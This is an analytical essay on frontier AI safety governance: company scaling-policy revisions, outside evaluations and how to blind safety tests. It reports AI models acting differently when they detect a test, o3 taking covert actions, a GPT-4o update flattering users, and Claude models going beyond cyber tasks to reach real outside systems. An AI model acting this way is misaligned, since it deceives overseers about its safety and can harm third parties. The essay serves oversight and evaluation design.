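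#### The end of the promise to pause

The largest revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says that it cannot follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally, because if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. Otherwise, it remains free to pause but does not promise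 to.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The essay *Responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) defends the change. Its author, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies, writes that one goal was to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, and that a commitment could do this without being ironclad, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. A critic replied in the essay's discussion that the original policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

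The critic has the better reading of the 2023 text, which printed the promise to pause in bold and warned against treating danger from rivals' models as an excuse. It allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The essay's argument fits the Opus 4 release, where the safeguards were ready in time. However, a company faces much less embarrassment over missing a requirement if it can rewrite the requirement first. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because its new policy says it will try not to weaken its safety goals merely because it is failing to meet them.

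It is hard to tell whether Anthropic made the change in advance. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which suggests that it did. But two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had said that one of its thresholds was increasingly difficult to rule out: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called the assessments behind that conclusion "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a separate report on sabotage risk.

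By July the policy no longer included that threshold. The new threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Another threshold, for models with extensive access to sensitive systems, covers some of the same danger.

Anthropic revised its test for doubled progress again in July. Under the new wording, a speedup that only offsets a slowdown does not count. Suppose AI progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace is not a strong reason to expect that. A reviewer could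 assess this argument without seeing any results, but Anthropic made the change only weeks before publishing the August risk report that applied the threshold.

#### What the new policy added

Some of the additions make Anthropic easier to check. It must disclose when it redacts a risk report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. The policy also keeps a requirement from the May 2025 version that an outside firm check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. This check will not consider "substantive outcomes", which makes it one of the few reviews in the industry that come close to judging decisions without regard to how they turned out.

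One of the new requirements could encourage outcome bias. Anthropic must look back at certain decisions to use models internally and discuss whether they seem reasonable given what it has learned since. The reviewers should write down what staff knew at the time of each decision before considering what happened afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Flattery is not among the catastrophic dangers that company frameworks cover, so no capability threshold applied. The release is therefore an example of a company deciding without one.

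OpenAI published its own account on 2 May. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured it. The company relied on the test results and user data, and later said this was the wrong decision. The same Obsolete article reports that, days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly.

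Condemning the decision simply because the update failed would be outcome bias. A fair judgement depends on what OpenAI knew on 25 April, and at least two faults were visible by then. The company had no test for a problem that its staff had already discussed. It also relied on users' preferences, although people tend to like flattery and a more flattering model can therefore seem more helpful. Someone who had read the test plan but never heard of the withdrawal could have made both criticisms.

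It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have listened to the uneasy testers. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and uneasy testers flag 7 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 25 flagged updates, 7 (28%) are harmful. A company that always overruled the testers would usually be right, and one that blocked every flagged update would hold back 18 harmless updates to stop 7 harmful ones.

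A better rule would require a short test of whatever made a tester uneasy. In this case, staff could have compared how often the old and new models agreed with users who were plainly mistaken. OpenAI apparently had no such rule, so it had to weigh testers' vague unease against good numbers when it was ready to launch.

In the same account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests were favorable. It made this change because of a bad result, which is a normal way to learn. The new rule was stricter and applied only to later releases, so nobody could reasonably accuse OpenAI of changing its standards to suit the result.

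### What happens to outside findings

Company frameworks mainly cover the company's own tests, and they often don't specify what should happen when an outsider finds a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined what usually happens. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 findings as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their predefined criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

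Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems recorded as having no response. The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific step, such as a new safeguard, and had credited the finding, so a fix made quietly would not count. The other 25 findings (14%) are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies act. Companies can also respond in ways that become public only because an evaluator keeps a tally, as in METR's review of gpt-oss, where OpenAI adopted 8 of 17 recommendations.

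Governments did little to fill the gap. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety. If a company fixes a fault silently, its users may be just as safe, but nobody outside can tell whether the company followed its rule. Before an evaluator starts work, a company could promise in its framework to answer each serious finding publicly within, say, 60 days. It could announce a fix, reject the finding with reasons, or explain why it needed more time. Anthropic's current policy does not oblige it to answer outside reviewers. The policy gives them up to 30 days to comment on a risk report, starting around the time the board receives it. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision.

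### When a rule ought to change

The best defence of these revisions is that a company would be foolish to keep a rule it knows to be bad. In 2023 Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Nobody had yet built the models that the higher safety levels described, and some of the first tests were only placeholders. Elicitation methods also improve, so a test set two years ago might now miss a dangerous ability. Gringras had to replace a registered set of questions for a similar reason, which improved the study.

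Anthropic also wrote in its 2024 reflections that naming the worrying results in advance helps to stop commercial pressure from eroding its standards, although the thresholds may be crude or arbitrary. Five months later it stopped naming the tests. It may have been right that they were too crude, but dropping them also removed this protection against commercial pressure, which has hardly eased since.

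A company can often improve a rule without losing the benefit of setting rules before the results, by applying the new rule to the next model and reporting the current model under the old rule too. If the old test was bad, readers will see why. This works less well when the old rule would force an expensive pause for no good reason. The company then needs some way to show that it is revising the rule honestly.

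### Telling honest revision from moved goalposts

Three questions help to distinguish the two: whether the company dated the change, whether it explained the change, and whether it made the change before it knew the relevant result. Anthropic and OpenAI dated and explained all the changes in this table, so the distinction here depends on the third question.

| Change | Direction | Made before the relevant result? |
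|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops naming tests in advance and relaxes its rule on autonomy, October 2024 | Mostly looser | Unclear; staff had a forecast |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3, March 2025 | Looser | Unclear; testing of Opus 4 went on throughout its training |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Looser | Almost certainly not |
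| OpenAI lets qualitative concerns block a launch, May 2025 | Stricter | No, but it applies only to later releases |
| Anthropic ends its unilateral promise to pause, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Unclear; one threshold was already hard to rule out |
| Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research, July 2026 | Looser | Unclear; it applied the threshold within weeks |

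It is often unclear whether a company changed a rule before or after seeing the results, because a changelog records when the rule changed but not when staff first saw the scores. Companies could easily publish that date too, and an embedded evaluator could confirm it. Companies could also freeze the rules for a model once they start testing it. Stricter rules could still take effect at any time, since a company rarely has a selfish reason to make its release harder.

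Passing this test does not make a change wise, and a late change may still be correct. When a company wants to loosen a rule after testing has begun, it could ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to judge the argument. Anthropic could have asked an outside security expert whether ASL-3 needed to cover sophisticated insiders, without revealing how Opus 4 had performed or which defences were ready. If the expert had agreed in writing that it didn't need to, the eight days would have mattered much less.

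## Practical limits of blinding inside fast-moving laboratories

An outside expert can judge a late rule change fairly only if they have time to read the argument for it and don't already know the scores. Both conditions are hard to meet at a company that is about to release a model.

### Time to read a plan

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews how long outside evaluators get with a model before its release. Some have had more than 20 business days, some less than a week, and some no access at all. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but have no time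 to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Companies have little reason to slow down. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate of about one model every 12 days, outside evaluators would have had two or three Google models to test at any one time if they had spent 20 business days (28 calendar days) on each.

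Reviewing a separate plan for each model would add to the wait. Google could release two or three models in the 33 days that the 2021 NeurIPS workshop took to decide on its short proposals. Journals can take much longer to review a registered report because reviewers often ask for a revised plan before accepting it.

Much of the delay comes from finding reviewers and waiting for them to start. PCI Registered Reports offers scheduled review to avoid this. Authors submit a short summary while they are still writing the plan, an editor books reviewers for an agreed date, and the authors deliver the full plan just before that date. An AI company usually knows roughly when it will finish training a model, so it could also book reviewers in advance.

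It would save more time by having reviewers approve one standing protocol for many models. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point more than the previous model, and such a small step rarely calls for a new test plan. (A model can still improve sharply at one dangerous task while its general score barely moves, so the company should run the tests anyway.)

The protocol could also make the amount of testing depend on early results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such a system as its ideal in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they reveal something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work. A large jump in ability leads to several weeks of expert testing, which may include a trial with human volunteers. AISI concedes that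 nobody knows how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones. A blind reviewer should therefore examine most closely the score that triggers the next stage, because a model that wrongly stays below it gets no further testing.

More time does not always make a test better. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change the model so much during 20 business days that the evaluators are testing a version customers will never use.

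### Plans that go out of date

A standing protocol saves time, but it can become obsolete. *Frontier Lag*, the preregistered audit by Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, shows how far slow research can fall behind. They compared the best model tested in each of 12,668 academic papers with the best model available when the researchers probably ran the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

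The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, and this gap has been growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

The figure of 10.45 is probably too high. Only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text stated when the researchers ran their tests. For most of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the researchers actually ran their tests a year before publication, the audit compared their model with rivals that did not exist at the time. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, but researchers who report their dates may be more careful about choosing a model.

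Slow peer review is only one possible cause. Some researchers may have chosen older models because those models were cheap or because they had no access to the best ones, and the audit cannot separate these explanations. Gringras and Salahshoor made a similar choice in the audit itself, switching from the AI model they had registered for extracting information from the papers to one that cost about 7% as much per token. They disclosed the change.

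An AI company tests its own latest model, so it avoids this lag, but its methods can still go out of date. METR's hardest software tasks, for instance, were too easy to establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. Google recently gave its Gemini models an extra-high effort level, which a protocol written a few months earlier could not have mentioned. A protocol could require testers to try every available setting and count the most dangerous score. Testing only at the highest level would not be enough, because Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at extra-high on one visual-reasoning test.

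AISI uses different tasks for elicitation and for the final test, mainly so that testers do not overestimate a model by practising on the test. This separation would also help keep a protocol current, because testers could use any new method on the practice tasks while the final tasks and pass marks stayed fixed. When reviewers approve the final tasks, they could also approve a harder set for use when a model solves nearly all of the first.

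### Too many people who know the score

Staff see scores throughout training because they test unfinished versions of a model to find faults. There are good reasons to do more of this. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a misaligned model could do serious damage while the company is using it internally. But with earlier testing, more people know roughly how the model will score long before anyone reviews the final test.

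Companies do not seem to publish who sees which scores, so we can only guess how often scores reach reviewers who should not see them. Suppose 20 people know a score, and each independently has a 5% chance of accidentally revealing it to a particular reviewer. The chance that the reviewer hears it from at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Reviewers can also infer a result that nobody has told them. A launch event in the company calendar suggests that executives expect the model to pass. When a new model is only slightly better than the last one, reviewers can estimate its scores well from its predecessor's published scores, so their review is never completely blind.

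A company could still hide quite a lot by giving different jobs to different people.

| Job | What the person needs to know | What the company can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Scores on practice tasks | The final tasks, and scores on them |
| Running the final tests | Which model it is and how to get the most out of it | The running total |
| Grading answers | The grading rules | Which model wrote each answer, and the running total |
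| Reviewing the protocol | The tests, pass marks and planned tools | Every score of the new model |
| Deciding on release | All the results | Nothing |

Hiding the running total from testers matters because a tester who knows a model is safely below the pass mark has less reason to keep trying new methods. The people who decide on release have to see everything, so the protection at that stage is that they can't quietly change the pass marks.

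The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that internal teams know their systems deeply and that external assessors can add independence and specialised expertise. This suggests using a company's own staff for elicitation and outsiders to review the protocol and check the grades.

Charnock and colleagues list ways to protect a company's secrets from visiting evaluators, such as separating duties, using accounts that expire automatically, and logging who opens which files. The same tools could keep scores from reviewers. The log would be especially useful because an auditor could later check whether a supposedly blind reviewer had opened the results, though it would not show whether the reviewer had heard about them in conversation.

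### A subject that recognises the test

Even if everyone involved is blinded, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to edit o3's written reasoning and see whether thoughts about being tested changed its behaviour. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a simpler experiment on two Claude models, adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour.

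| Model | What the researchers changed | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Removed reasoning about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 | Inserted reasoning about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Said that the task was a test | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Said that the task was a test | 34% | 7% |

Misbehaviour means covert actions for o3 and taking a forbidden shortcut for the Claude models. The Claude figures come from a couple of days' work on a single task that tempts a model to cheat, and peralice calls them very tentative. But the effects are large enough to change a decision. If a company had set a limit of 20% for covert actions, then in the first experiment o3 would have passed with its reasoning intact and failed once the thoughts about testing were gone.

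Models do not always put such thoughts into words. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for expressed awareness. Anthropic later used a similar approach to audit Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little or nothing about how those choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results slightly or distrust them altogether.

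Outside testers can copy peralice's method without special access by adding the line to a random half of the runs. A large difference between the two halves shows that the model adjusts its behaviour to the test. No difference is harder to interpret, because a model that already recognises every test will also behave the same with or without the line. To check for this, testers would have to make the model less likely to recognise a test, by editing its reasoning or suppressing the internal activity linked to testing. Apollo Research wants companies to give outside evaluators the access this requires.

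Awareness checks could become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Reviewers who approve an awareness check in a standing protocol should therefore reassess it for each important new model.

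### Alarms that cannot wait

In August 2026 AISI reported that one of its tests had gone wrong. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

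Suppose a blinding rule had barred everyone from reading the transcripts until all 43 runs were over. If the runs took place one after another and the nine bad ones came in random order among them, there was a 93% chance that at least one would be in the first ten. Someone watching live could have stopped the test then and probably prevented most of the other bad runs.

Blinding must never delay an alarm. The company can replace a blind reviewer who learns a result from an alarm, but nobody can undo the damage a model does by breaking into somebody's computers while staff wait for the scheduled unblinding date.

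Warnings can go unnoticed even without blinding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system. Anthropic discovered this only in August, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents had missed the set containing this one. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. A rule that discouraged staff from reading transcripts would make such delays more likely.

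AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it now monitors tests in real time and controls internet access more tightly. Live monitoring is compatible with blinding if the monitor and the grader are different people. The monitor has to see what the model is doing but does not need to know how many tasks it has solved. Drug trials divide the work in the same way, with a monitoring committee that sees the results while the doctors stay blind.

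The protocol should list events that always trigger an alarm, such as contact with a real outside computer, and let the monitor raise one for anything else that looks dangerous. The alarm should go straight to people with the power to stop the test or the release. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let embedded evaluators communicate with the board promptly and without filtering, which would help when the executives are busy preparing a launch. Staff could misuse alarms to get an early look at the scores, so the company should log each alarm and the reason for it, but only after acting on the alarm.

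### Results that few people may see

Secrecy makes it easier to hide a score, since few people will see a dangerous result about pathogens anyway, but it makes reviewers harder to find. AISI notes that detailed analysis of how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive information. Even the test plan may therefore be too dangerous to show to an ordinary referee, and the few specialists cleared to read it may already be working on the test.

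Splitting the review would limit how many people see the questions about pathogens. A statistician can check the number of runs, the pass mark and the blinding without reading them. Only the person who judges whether the questions cover the danger needs to see them.

Results can also be checked without being published. Apollo Research suggests that an independent third party could examine sensitive material inside a company and publish only its conclusion. A simpler option is a yes-or-no statement from the company. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is better than no statement, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. A reviewer who had approved the pass mark beforehand could instead confirm whether the model met it, without revealing the score.

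### An illustration: ten working days for one release

The following schedule is an illustration with invented staffing, and no company is known to use it. It assumes that outside reviewers approved the company's standing protocol before the company trained the model. The protocol contains the tests, the pass marks, the alarm rules and a harder set of tasks in reserve. Writing and reviewing it takes 30 person-days every six months.

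| Working day | What happens | Who does it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers read a description of the new model's tools and settings, without scores, and update the protocol if necessary. The coordinator then locks the tests and pass marks. | 2 outside reviewers, 1 coordinator | 3 |
| 2–3 | Testers use practice tasks to find out how to get the most from the model. | 4 testers, 1 monitor | 10 |
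| 4–5 | Testers run the final tasks on the new model and an older one, telling the models in a random half of the runs that they are in a test. | 4 testers, 1 monitor | 10 |
| 6–7 | Graders score the mixed answers under code letters, then guess which model wrote each one. | 3 graders | 6 |
| 8 | A small group opens the codes and records whether the model met each pass mark, before anyone else sees the results. | 3 people from outside the test team, 1 coordinator | 4 |
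| 9 | The reviewers see the results and check the grading, the awareness test and any departures from the protocol. They may reopen the methods. | 2 outside reviewers, 1 coordinator | 3 |
| 10 | Executives decide and record their reasons. | 2 executives, 1 coordinator | 3 |

The schedule takes 16 people a total of 39 person-days. At Google's recent pace, a company would release about 15 models in six months, so the 30 person-days spent on the protocol would add 2 per model, for a total of 41 person-days each.

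Testing would take most of the 41 person-days even without blinding and advance review. Those two steps account for about 13 person-days: 4 for the reviewers, 4 for the coordinator, 2 for the protocol, and roughly 3 for grading the older model's answers. They also add two days to the schedule, and the company could finish the first day's work while the model was still in training.

Fifteen releases would take about 615 person-days, or nearly five people working full time for six months. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI used six people for four months, or about 520 person-days. A large company could therefore afford the reviews, though finding good reviewers may be harder than paying them. It could also save the full schedule for important releases and run only the automated tests on small updates.

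Suppose the protocol sets a limit of 5% on how often the model may complete a dangerous task, and the model succeeds once in 60 runs. As calculated earlier, the upper bound on its success rate is then 7.7%, which exceeds the limit, so the model fails. The executives can delay the release, add safeguards that the protocol accepts for this case, or override the result. To override it, they must sign a log entry that states which limit the model exceeded, why they think the release is safe anyway, who disagreed, and when they will review the decision. The board and an outside evaluator receive the entry the same day.

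Executives might contest a failed evaluation by arguing that the task was unrealistic. The two original reviewers would already know the result, so the coordinator would need a third reviewer who doesn't. The request could reveal the failure, since executives would have no reason to contest a pass. To disguise it, the coordinator could send the reviewer objections to five different tasks, only one of which had led to the failure.

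An alarm at any point would interrupt the schedule. If the monitor detected the model contacting a real outside computer on day 4, the tests would stop, and the executives and the security team would know within minutes. The coordinator would replace any reviewer who heard about it before day 9, which would take perhaps two person-days.

Ten working days is half the time the European code recommends for most outside evaluations, and a trial with human volunteers would take longer than that. The company would have to start such a trial earlier, on an unfinished version of the model, and use the ten days to check whether the final version had become more capable. It would also need a separate review before its own staff began to use the model, which may happen months before day 1.
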